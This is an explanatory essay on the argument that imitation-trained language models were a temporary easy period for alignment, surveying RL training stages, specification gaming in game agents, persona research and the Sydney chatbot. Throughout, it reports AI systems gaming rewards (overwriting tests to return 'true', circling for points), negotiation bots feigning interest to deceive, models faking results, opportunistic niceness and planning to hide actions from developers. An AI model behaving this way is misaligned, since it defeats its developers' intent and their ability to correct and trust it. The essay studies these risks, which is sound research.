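# Were imitation-trained language models a temporary easy period for AI alignment?

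## What does the argument say?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. Much of the research in the 2010s was on agents that learned by trial and error, many of them in games, and those agents often scored highly in ways that defeated the purpose of the task. The language models that followed, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, learned mainly by imitating human writing. They have had plenty of faults, but their behavior has generally looked more human than the older agents' behavior did.

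According to the interlude argument, imitation-trained language models were a temporary easy period for alignment. On this account, the models behaved tolerably because they copied people, but developers are now adding more of the trial-and-error training that shaped the older agents. As they do, the copied decency will weaken and the loophole-seeking will return. If so, people who were reassured by the early chatbots were wrong to expect the same behavior from later models.

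The argument combines three predictions, which need not all come true. Models may exploit the objectives that developers set them, their character may stop being humanlike, and people may lose the ability to read their reasoning. For example, a model could cheat on programming tests and still be kind to a user in distress, or have an excellent character but reason in a shorthand that people can't read.

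### From raw text to a chatbot

Developers begin with pretraining, which trains the model to match existing text and uses no reward. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. *Where do you get your capabilities from?* (2023), by the pseudonymous forum author tailcalled, gives the example of "The capital of Germany is", after which training favors "Berlin".

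The product is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, the fullest statement of the interlude argument, gives the case of a base model that receives the question "What's the largest island in Indonesia?" It may well carry on with more trivia questions, as if the text were a quiz sheet. (Byrnes is an alignment researcher who works largely from neuroscience.)

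Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with that. People write or choose good answers, and the model learns to reproduce them by predicting the next piece of text, as it did in pretraining. For the Indonesian question, the training text would be the question followed by a short, correct reply. Pretraining and SFT are both imitation learning, but in SFT people pick the text with care.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score represents human approval. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* illustrates this with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer describes the Apollo program, which "culminated in" a lunar landing.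 The other describes how people built a special rocket and two astronauts walked around and came home safely. A human rater would presumably pick the second. Developers train a separate model on many such choices to predict raters' preferences, and its predictions serve as the scores. They often add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting distribution of outputs and so keeps the changes from RLHF fairly small.

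Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with an automatic check. The model earns a point if its code passes a test suite, or if its answer to a math problem matches the answer key. The check doesn't cover how the model reached the result. Byrnes mentions a setup in which a model could earn the point by overwriting the tests with a line that always returns "true".

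In RLAIF, another language model gives the score. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, developed by the AI company Anthropic. Developers write principles using ordinary words such as "harmful" or "illegal", a model scores answers on whether they follow these principles, and training favors the answers that do. If a user asked for help with a burglary, a refusal would score higher than a list of tools. RLAIF is usually used for the same kinds of tasks as RLHF, and Byrnes treats the two as one stage that comes before RLVR.

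Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. A primer from PyTorch, the open-source machine-learning project, describes it as the way to teach models to answer as humans like and to reason. RLHF and RLAIF mostly do the first, and RLVR mostly does the second, which is the much greater concern in the interlude argument.

### Five premises

1. Imitation of human text supplies a model with humanlike dispositions, ordinary decency among them.
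2. RL rewards success by any means that the score lets through.
3. More RL weakens what imitation supplied.
4. Developers will keep adding RL.
5. What is left resembles the older RL agents: capable, and indifferent to whatever the score leaves out.

Few people dispute the observation behind the first premise. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic's staff, grants that most current large language models are "pretty well aligned". Byrnes adds a mechanism. In pretraining, the observation that the next letter is "a" turns directly into a tendency to output "a" in that context. A person who sees a stranger queue for ice cream, by contrast, learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but joins it only if he already wants some or wants to fit in. A pretrained model picks up the behavior without first needing such a desire, and Byrnes thinks that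 human-like desires and habits come along with the behavior because they underlie it.

He also estimates that 99 percent of a language model's competence comes from this source. He supports this with an example he calls somewhat made up, in which a model's chance of producing a correct proof of some hard theorem is 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after RLHF or RLAIF, and 30 percent after RLVR. In this example, pretraining doubles the probability about 156 times, RLHF about 3 times and RLVR about 5 times. That makes pretraining's share of the doublings 95 percent rather than 99, though the difference matters little when the inputs are guesses. A bigger worry is that counting doublings does not show what each one changed, and eight that changed a model's aims could matter more for safety than a hundred that added to its knowledge of facts.

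Premise 2 describes what training rewards, but this does not establish premise 3's claim about how those rewards change the model. A test suite rewards working code whether or not the model is honest, but training on it does not necessarily make the model dishonest. If honesty never lowers the score, RL does not directly select against it. Premise 3 also requires either that decency often lowers the score or that a general habit of ruthlessness spreads from the tasks that reward it.

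Premise 5 allows for an exception. Byrnes regards humans as RL systems too, with an inborn reward function that makes kindness and norm-following feel good in themselves. He claims that RL will produce a callous agent unless somebody writes a reward function with equivalent social drives, and that nobody yet knows how to do this.

### How the argument took shape

Jan Leike (2022), then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, listed among his reasons for optimism that AI systems had become more favorable to alignment than they first looked. Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *Success without dignity*, thought the favorable feature was their training, which used "lots of generative pretraining, tiny amounts of reinforcement learning". This training gave a model many human-like concepts and few opportunities to score better by deceiving its supervisors. Karnofsky already guessed that the situation would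 get worse.

The theoretical half came from tailcalled, who asked where an AI system's abilities come from. Two sources are imitation of capable people and consequentialism, defined broadly as searching for whatever actions work, which includes classical RL. Alignment researchers had long relied on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any degree of intelligence can serve any goal. Tailcalled argued that the thesis applies to systems that search but not to systems that imitate, because the human actions they copy already serve human values. But tailcalled also argued that imitation gets a system to about the level of the best humans and not far beyond, so consequentialism would "remain relevant". This account contains early versions of premises 1 and 4.

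Byrnes joined the debate in December 2023 with *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose had put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Byrnes replied that they would have to discard nearly all of their essay if future AI learned in a substantially different way from the language models of the day, and he asked them to say so in advance. He declined to take a side on future AI trained much like those models. At this point his argument was about a successor technology and hardly addressed the risk of language models themselves going bad.

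OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning model", in September 2024. RL had trained it to write out a long chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Abram Demski (2024) objected that November in *o1 is a bad idea*. He pointed out that GPT-4 does not respond to a request for a paperclip plan by proposing to convert the solar system into paperclips. He argued that it had learned informal human concepts well enough to be useful while still taking account of things like the preservation of life, and that o1-style training put this at risk by moving back towards a world in which developers must specify values exactly. In the discussion under the post, he called human imitation "a relatively safe outer-optimization target", meaning a fairly safe thing to train a system towards.

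Demski also argued that if training rewards any chain of thought that ends in a better answer, the text can drift into an internal language that works for the model but means little to a human reader. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024), a forum post from the following month, made both complaints. Its author had argued in the spring of 2023 that pure language modeling was a relatively safe path because training a system to mimic people puts only weak pressure on it to surpass them. He accepted RLHF as long as it did not greatly increase ability, but he objected to open-ended RL because it rewards planning ahead.

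One commenter on Demski's post disagreed, attributing the safety of language models to their limited ability and to how well developers can steer them with data. The commenter also expected RL with very infrequent feedback to stay uncompetitive until AI had already automated alignment research, which contradicts premise 4, at least for the most worrying kind of RL.

### Byrnes's three charts

In June 2025, Byrnes combined these arguments in *Foom & Doom 2: Technical alignment is hard*. It centers on a row of three pie charts, each dividing a language model's behavior into lasting niceness, niceness that lasts only until there is an opportunity for betrayal, and incoherent or grumpy behavior.

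Byrnes argues that pretraining gives models much more of the lasting kind of niceness than the opportunistic kind, because people who are nice in internet text do not usually turn into callous backstabbers when the situation changes. Pretrained models also show a good deal of incoherence.

RLHF then selects for nice behavior, which removes most of the incoherence. But a rater who sees only the behavior cannot tell lasting niceness from opportunistic niceness, so both grow in proportion. To use invented figures, if a model starts with 50 parts lasting niceness, 5 parts opportunistic niceness and 45 parts incoherence, removing all the incoherence leaves about 91% lasting and 9% opportunistic, which is still a ratio of ten to one. Byrnes places the language models of mid-2024 at this stage, and he agrees with most alignment researchers that it would be odd to suspect them of being secret sociopaths.

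RLVR selects for success, and in the third chart the opportunistic slice grows while everything else shrinks. Byrnes describes this as an exchange rate, meaning how much the opportunistic share grows for a given gain in competence. He expects developers to improve the rate. Some early training environments had bugs that let models succeed by lying and cheating, and he presumes that developers will fix those. He says he does not know whether developers can ever gain competence without any growth in the opportunistic share.

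The charts have no percentages. Byrnes calls them an "oversimplified schematic diagram", and the slices represent his beliefs rather than measurements. The first two charts depend on his assumption that niceness in human text is mostly sincere.

The third rests on his theory of RL and on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. Those reports describe models that fake a result or misstate what they did. The chart puts this behavior in the same slice as feigning kindness while waiting for a chance to betray, which is much more serious. Evidence of cheating supports premise 2 well, but it only weakly supports the growth of that slice.

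### Dilution and replacement

The charts illustrate the first version of the argument, gradual dilution. In this version, language models remain the leading technology, RL makes up a growing share of their training, and their humanlike dispositions weaken with each generation. This version needs all five premises. If any one fails, the models may still turn out dangerous, but for a different reason.

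In the second version, Byrnes expects "brain-like" AI to replace language models. It would learn by RL with no imitation stage, so it would have no niceness to dilute, and premise 3 is unnecessary. In place of premise 4, the argument needs a forecast that somebody will build such a system and that it will outdo language models. The argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 5. Premise 1 only explains why the good behavior of today's models is no guide to how such a system would behave.

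Byrnes holds the second version with much more confidence. He does not think language models will reach human-level generality. If they do, he expects it to happen "via eliminating all the reasons" that they are not badly misaligned now, which would again involve dilution. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied under the post that the two technologies may not stay distinct, because language models could serve as components of RL-based systems. In that case, the amount of imitation left in the system would matter more than what the technology is called.

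If a language model kept its character through a great deal of RL, that would be evidence against dilution but would barely affect the case for replacement.

### What would count against each premise

Premise 1 would be weaker if base models, or models with only SFT on top, regularly behaved well until they could gain from betrayal and then betrayed. Bad behavior alone would not be enough to weaken it. Byrnes mentions the death threats from Sydney, the early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a caveat about how models generalize.

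Premise 2 would be seriously weakened if a model trained for a long time in an environment with a loophole it was able to exploit, but didn't exploit it even though doing so would have earned a higher score.

A good test of premise 3 would give the same base model increasing amounts of RLVR and assess its character at each step. Finding no change would count against the premise, but only if the tests included situations where the model had something to gain from bad behavior and saw no sign that anyone was watching. By Byrnes's own account, lasting and opportunistic niceness look the same in ordinary conversation, so a pleasant chat can neither refute nor support his argument.

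The fourth premise is a forecast about companies. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* repeats AI researcher Yann LeCun's old comparison of pretraining to a cake, supervised learning to the icing and RL to the cherry on top. It adds that, with agents, RL may take a larger share of computing power than the cherry suggests. Premise 4 would fail if that share stopped growing or if developers found a way to get the same skills by imitation.

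The relevant evidence for premise 5 is the kind of failures that heavily RL-trained models show. They might fail as people do, by cutting corners under pressure or hiding an embarrassing mistake, while still caring about things that no reward function scored. That would be a real problem, but it would not mean that the older agents had returned.

The persona selection model, the main rival to the interlude argument, would predict something like this. On this view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, characters with traits and aims, and post-training selects one and refines it. Byrnes describes post-training up to now in much the same way, as "privileging some pretrained behavioral patterns over other pretrained behavioral patterns". He disagrees with the rival view about whether, as RLVR grows, training will keep selecting among humanlike characters or start to build behavior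 that belongs to none of them.

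## What did reinforcement learning do to earlier game-playing agents?

When Byrnes and others warn that loophole-seeking will return, they are thinking of cases from the 2010s, mostly from video games and simulations. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case, an RL agent that the company trained on a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race.

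The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. While doing this, it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It did not finish the race, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

### Why circling wins

An invented example shows why. Suppose that finishing a race earns 100 points once and ends the run, that circling earns 10 points every 5 seconds, and that a run lasts at most 120 seconds. An agent that circles the whole time earns 240 points, while one that finishes the race earns 100, so RL favors circling. The agent will probably also discover circling early, because a boat that steers at random sometimes hits a target but almost never completes a course.

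Raising the prize doesn't fully fix this. If finishing is worth 300 points and the course takes a minute, the boat scores the most by circling for the first minute to collect 120 points and then racing, for a total of 420, so it finishes, but probably in last place.

The calculation uses only the points and the clock. The score doesn't include what the designer meant, so the agent isn't defying an instruction when it circles. Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind built this gap between score and intent into a set of small test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Each environment has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden measure of how well it does what the designers want. If the two differ, the researchers call it a specification problem.

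Better scoring rules exist. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), DeepMind's overview of such cases, treats the boat's targets as badly designed reward shaping. Reward shaping means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. It can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based". This means the designer assigns a value to every position, and each shaping reward equals the change in value as the agent moves. On a race course, that could mean one point for each meter gained and one point off for each meter lost. A full circle would earn nothing overall because it ends where it started.

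### Blocks, hands and a paused game

Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples by 2020 of agents that earned reward without doing what their designers intended. In one, the designers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the agent flipped the red block over instead. In another, a simulated robot that was learning to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which worked only because of a flaw in the simulated physics.

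Human judgment didn't always prevent this. In one grasping task, the reward came from a model of human feedback, an early relative of RLHF. The agent learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluator into thinking the agent had grasped it.

Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification, not the learning algorithm, which did what it was built to do. They say a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so correct specification matters more as agents improve. They also say the same inventiveness can be welcome, as with move 37, a surprising and pivotal move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They know of no objective way to separate good surprises from bad ones.

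Byrnes also cites PlayFun, a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. He lists it among RL algorithms, but it isn't one. Murphy (2013) presented the method in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* at a joke conference on April 1, but assured readers that the work was real. The program takes a short recording of a person playing a game and finds values in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory that tend to go up, such as the score or the level number. It treats increases in those values as winning and searches possible button presses in an emulator for ones that raise them.

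PlayFun therefore used its human data only to work out a score. OpenAI's post instead recommended, as one remedy for cases like the boat, having the agent learn from demonstrations by imitating how a person completes the task. Since the vast majority of people would try to finish the course, so would the agent. This idea, published years before ChatGPT, is close to premise 1 of the interlude argument, but it doesn't address what happens if developers add RL after the imitation.

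### AlphaZero

RL can also produce great ability without human examples. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given only the rules and began with random play.

AlphaZero has a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses both to simulate how the game might continue, then chooses a move based on those simulations. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and each game ends with a score of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimates move closer to the actual results and its move probabilities move closer to the search's choices. The improved network makes the next search stronger,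 which gives the network better choices to learn from.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. In shogi, or Japanese chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Elmo in under two hours and later lost 8 of their 100 games.

AlphaZero supports the claim in premise 5 that RL agents can be very capable. It provides little evidence about loopholes, because in chess the score and the designers' purpose are nearly the same. An agent trained without human data can still arrive at human habits if they help it win. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero had discovered all 12 of the openings people play most often, and had played each of them frequently during training. But whether a beginner enjoys the game doesn't affect the result, so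 nothing in the training would make AlphaZero go easy on one.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects future brain-like AI to have more in common on safety with MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, than with language models. These programs are therefore relevant to the replacement version of his argument. They provide no evidence about the dilution version, because they had no imitation training for reinforcement learning to dilute.

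### Bots that learned to haggle

The closest early tests of dilution come from agents that learned first from human examples and then through RL. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained negotiation bots at Facebook. They paid people online to hold 5,808 short text conversations in which two players divided a set of books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, totaling 10 points for the whole set, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

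The researchers first trained a network to imitate these conversations. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then used RL, with the bot's points from each negotiation as the reward. When both bots in a conversation kept learning, their language diverged from human language. So the researchers kept the partner fixed as a copy of the imitation-trained bot, and gave the learning bot one update on the human conversations after every four RL updates. They also tried a planning method, in which the bot drafts 10 possible replies, simulates how the conversation might continue after each, and sends the one with the best expected score.

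| How the bot worked | Points against the imitation bot (bot vs. partner) | Points against people (bot vs. person) | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 vs. 5.5 | 4.7 vs. 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Imitation and RL | 7.1 vs. 4.2 | 4.3 vs. 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation and planning | 7.3 vs. 5.1 | 5.2 vs. 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Imitation, RL and planning | 8.3 vs. 4.2 | 4.6 vs. 4.2 | 57.2% |

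RL worked very well against the bot's training partner but much less well against people. The bots tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The bot with both RL and planning beat its human partners on average, but it earned 4.6 points, slightly less than the imitation-only bot. Most of its gains appeared only against a simulated partner that rarely walked away.

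With the safeguards on, RL changed the language only a little. Lewis and colleagues found that perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts what people wrote, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 after RL. On another measure, which ranked real human messages by the probability each bot assigned them, RL alone made almost no difference, while planning made the bots clearly less humanlike. The researchers note that such a gap may reflect a different strategy rather than worse English.

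Two changes in behavior matter more for the interlude argument. First, the bots sometimes feigned interest in items that were worthless to them so they could "concede" them later. In one conversation, a bot that valued only the hats asked for everything except the ball, then gave up the books as if compromising, and got its full 10 points. Lewis and colleagues observe that people in the data were generally honest, so a bot trained by imitation would be unlikely to send a deceptive message, even though such a message could earn a high reward. They report numerous cases but give no rate and no comparison with the imitation-only bot, so the paper doesn't show how much of the deception came from RL.

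The bots also began messages with phrases such as "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer. In the human conversations, messages that opened this way usually came near the end, and the partner rarely kept bargaining afterwards. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the bots had learned this pattern and used the phrases because they seemed to help offers succeed. The bots still used human wording but no longer meant what people mean by it, which frustrated their human partners.

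These networks were tiny by later standards and had no pretraining on general text. They had learned how people bargain over items such as hats, which is much narrower than learning a whole character.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centers, and almost nobody does this without help from other players. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages. They write their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack only if the two orders match exactly. Players therefore depend on shared expectations about who will do what.

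In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained an agent on more than 150,000 human games, then used RL through self-play, in which the agent played against copies of itself. According to later researchers, the RL version did better among other self-play agents but worse against agents that imitated people.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent, DORA, without human data. DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of the game, with an average score of 78 percent after a correction for luck. But in the seven-player game, where equally good players would average 14.3 percent of the points each, DORA got 11.0 percent against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games. A single SearchBot got only 1.1 percent against six copies of DORA.

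So DORA had learned conventions that worked well with copies of itself but not with outsiders, human or AI. When the researchers trained DORA a second time from a different random start, each version did badly against six copies of the other, scoring 7.5 percent and 3.2 percent.

An agent that started from human games did far better against human-like opponents, scoring 36.3 percent against six SearchBots. But to get that result, the researchers had to freeze the human-trained part that suggested moves and stop training early.

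A follow-up, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), examined this drift by tracking how well different agents predicted the moves in about 630 human games they had not trained on. An agent that began from human play and then went through unrestricted RL moved further from human play as training went on. This is probably the clearest early evidence for something like premise 3, because starting from human play was not enough to keep the agent humanlike.

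The same paper introduced a remedy, an agent called Diplodocus. During training, a KL penalty keeps each player close to a fixed model of human play. The strength of the penalty varies, so some players stick closely to human habits and others pursue points more freely. In real games, Diplodocus models its opponents as the same mix, but after the opening turn it applies only a very weak penalty to its own moves so that it can play to win.

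Against a varied group of bots, DORA scored 13 percent and the unrestricted agent with a human start scored 15 percent. Keeping the human move suggestions fixed during training raised this to 20 percent, and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 percent. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one bot and six humans who did not know which player was the bot. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two Diplodocus versions ranked first and third and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to prove that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

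This is good news for people who hope to keep RL-trained models humanlike, but the case was favorable because the agent needed to work with humans, so understanding human play raised its score. A coding agent that works alone against a test suite gets no such benefit. The Diplomacy experiments also measured conventions of play, not decency. Diplomacy players often betray their allies, and an accurate imitation of them would too.

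### How far does the comparison go?

The famous cases are a poor guide to how common the problem was, because researchers collected them for being striking. Krakovna's master list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, covers behaviors that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", and it doesn't count the agents that people trained without incident. It also includes evolutionary algorithms, which improve candidates by selection rather than RL. PlayFun used neither evolutionary algorithms nor RL. All these cases involve a strong search for a high score, and RL is one kind of search.

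Many RL agents did what their designers wanted. Even in its post about the boat, OpenAI says that imperfect but measurable stand-ins for a goal often work well. But the successes are a biased sample too, as Byrnes explains in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Developers train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like it. If the boat goes in circles, they can add waypoints or delete the targets, and the agent they eventually present may behave well.

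That process depends on developers noticing the fault, which is easy when a boat is burning in a lagoon, and being able to correct it. Byrnes predicts that the process will fail once an AI can plan around its developers' attempts to fix it, for instance by hiding what it is doing. Evidence from the game agents can't confirm or refute this, because none of them had any information about its developers.

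This ignorance is also the biggest difference between the old agents and language models. The boat agent had no concept of what a race was for or what OpenAI wanted from it. A language model has trained on a lot of text about races, rules and cheating, and it can usually explain what a task's designer had in mind. Byrnes still expects literal-minded failures to return in brain-like AI, because developers write RL reward functions in code, not natural language. That is a fair point about the reward, but an agent that understands a task's purpose may learn something different from the same reward than an agent that doesn't.

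It is unclear whether this understanding makes things better or worse. RL can only reinforce behavior that an agent tries, and a model that has learned from human racers might seldom try circling in a lagoon. But human text describes plenty of exploits, so the model might find a loophole much sooner than a boat that steers at random. It might then use the loophole while knowing that its developers would object, which the boat could not do.

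## Why does imitating human text produce humanlike behavior?

The game-playing agents discovered their habits by trial and error, whereas a language model starts with habits copied from human text. Premise 1 of the interlude argument depends on how that copying works.

Suppose a base model receives the words "My neighbor dropped her groceries, so I" and, based on similar stories in its training text, gives "helped" a probability of 60 percent and "laughed" 2 percent. During pretraining, these probabilities are only predictions about existing text. To generate new text, a program picks the next word at random according to the same probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The prediction that a person would help becomes a 60 percent chance that the model writes "helped", without anyone having to give the model a reason to prefer helping.

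In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation" of observations into behavior, because he thinks nothing like it happens in a brain. When you watch someone else, your brain predicts what you will see and hear. To act, it has to send commands to your own arms and mouth, and there is no straightforward way to translate those predictions into commands. People do copy each other, but only when something makes them want to, whereas pretraining makes a model imitate people without any such condition. For example, you are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

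A learner without this mechanism picks up facts but no new desires, like the onlooker at Byrnes's ice cream queue. Understanding other people's feelings doesn't change this, since hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking. Byrnes expects an AI that learns only by RL to observe people in this way. It could learn exactly how kindness works but be kind only when that served its goals.

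A model that learns to imitate human text also learns to represent people's aims, because predicting the text often requires it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, give an example in which a base model continues a story about Linda, who wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the continuation, David has been seeking the same job for months, so he writes her a lukewarm reference. To produce that, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what he is willing to do to a friend.

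The text so far determines whom the model imitates. After an abusive comment thread, the most likely continuation is more abuse. In 2021, Askell and colleagues used this to make a rudimentary assistant without changing the model. They placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

### One character among many

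In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend this account to finished chatbots. After pretraining, a model can simulate characters that include real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training selects one of these characters, called the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. Marks et al. compare the language model to an author. It makes sense to ask what the Assistant wants, just as it does with David, though it may be a mistake to ask what the language model wants.

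They claim no originality and credit several earlier writers, including the pseudonymous janus and nostalgebraist. In 2022, janus described language models as simulators, which can run characters with any goals without sharing them, much as the laws of physics apply to a saint and a murderer alike. nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025) describes how incomplete the developers' original sketch of the Assistant was. A language model has to fill such gaps from its training text. Anthropic similarly concedes, on its page about the Assistant's character, that the Assistant's personality is due to "countless associations latent in training data" that developers can't directly control.

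The persona selection model also describes how further training changes the Assistant. Each training example pairs a request with a reply, and training on it makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply.

In its strictest form, this is Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Suppose a language model starts with a 99 percent probability that the Assistant is a careful programmer and a 1 percent probability that he is a malicious one. The careful programmer slips a security hole into his code 1 percent of the time, and the malicious one 50 percent of the time. After one reply with a hole in it, the probability of malice is 0.01 × 0.5 divided by (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 34 percent. After a second, it is about 96 percent. This estimate is about the whole person, so it also changes the model's predictions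 of how he would behave in conversations that have nothing to do with code.

Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong, because post-training also adds things the base model lacked. But the strict version shows why a small amount of narrow training might have broad effects.

### Insecure code and old bird names

Betley and colleagues found such an effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They trained a language model by SFT to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world, although the training examples mentioned neither.

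If the requests in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, the broad misalignment doesn't appear, even though the code is the same. This suggests that the training doesn't simply damage the model. In the invented example above, a careful programmer would also write insecure code on request, so the code would no longer be evidence of malice. Developers use such requests as a remedy called inoculation prompting.

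In a related experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, a harmless behavior, and it began to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century. The persona selection model explains why the wrong number comes from the same period as the bird names, since a person who uses those names probably lived then. A general tendency towards bad answers wouldn't explain the match.

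A model can sometimes learn to act like a character from descriptions alone. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Tice and colleagues (2026) tested premise 1 more directly by varying how much of the pretraining text described AIs behaving badly or well. More descriptions of bad behavior made the assistant behave worse after post-training, and more descriptions of good behavior made it behave better. Dispositions from pretraining can therefore survive post-training. But the text they varied was about AI systems, so the experiment doesn't show how much of an assistant's ordinary decency comes from stories and conversations about people.

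Chatbots also show humanlike traits that developers had little reason to train for. One Claude model, which was running a small shop from a vending machine, promised to bring a customer's order itself and described the blazer and tie it had on. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when this happened. Marks and colleagues argue that such traits, especially those that make a model worse at its task, probably come from the human characters in the training text.

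Much of this is explanation after the fact, since most of the experiments surprised people. The theory would be more credible if someone had used it to predict the bird result.

### Looking inside the models

Researchers have also looked for the characters in the models' internal activity. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, which splits that activity into many separate signals, called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. They can also turn it up or down, which they call steering, and see whether the model's behavior changes.

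Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method on versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through narrow training. They looked for features that had become more active and found one, the "toxic persona" feature, that controlled the misalignment more strongly than the others. Steering with it could amplify or suppress the bad behavior. It was also active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters, so the narrow training seems to have strengthened a kind of character the model could already represent.

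Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar patterns, which they named persona vectors, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector to the model's activity produced the trait. Training data, instructions and examples in the conversation could all strengthen or weaken the same vector, which suggests that retraining a model and prompting it to play a role partly use the same internal mechanisms. The vector for evil broke down into smaller features for insults, conspiracy theories and psychological manipulation, each active on pretraining text with that kind of content.

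Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' activity, the Assistant Axis, that measures how Assistant-like the current character is. The Assistant is at one end, close to helpful human professionals. Steering a model toward the other end appears to make it stop identifying as an AI assistant. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, can also move a model away from the Assistant, and un-Assistant-like behavior becomes more common as it moves.

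They found the same axis in the base models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. This is strong evidence that post-training did not create the Assistant from nothing. It doesn't show that post-training only selects from existing characters, because post-training may also have added other things to the model.

Marks and colleagues themselves point out that features inherited from pretraining may be easier for current tools to interpret than features a model learns from scratch in post-training. Researchers would then find mostly inherited features even if the new ones mattered a great deal. Minder and colleagues did find features specific to post-trained models, which they estimated at under 1 percent of the total. That count is subject to the same bias, and a small share of the features could still have a large effect on behavior.

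### Sydney

A model that copies people can copy their vices. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot, internally codenamed Sydney, to its Bing search engine, using an early version of GPT-4. The chatbot got defensive, picked fights with users, insisted on false claims and told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, to leave his wife. Mollman (2023) reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that the chatbot had already rattled users months before the launch.

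Byrnes uses Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot, to illustrate what imitation alone can produce. He says that Sydney had gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning "with no RL at all", and that its pride, jealousy and spite came from the human text it was trained on.

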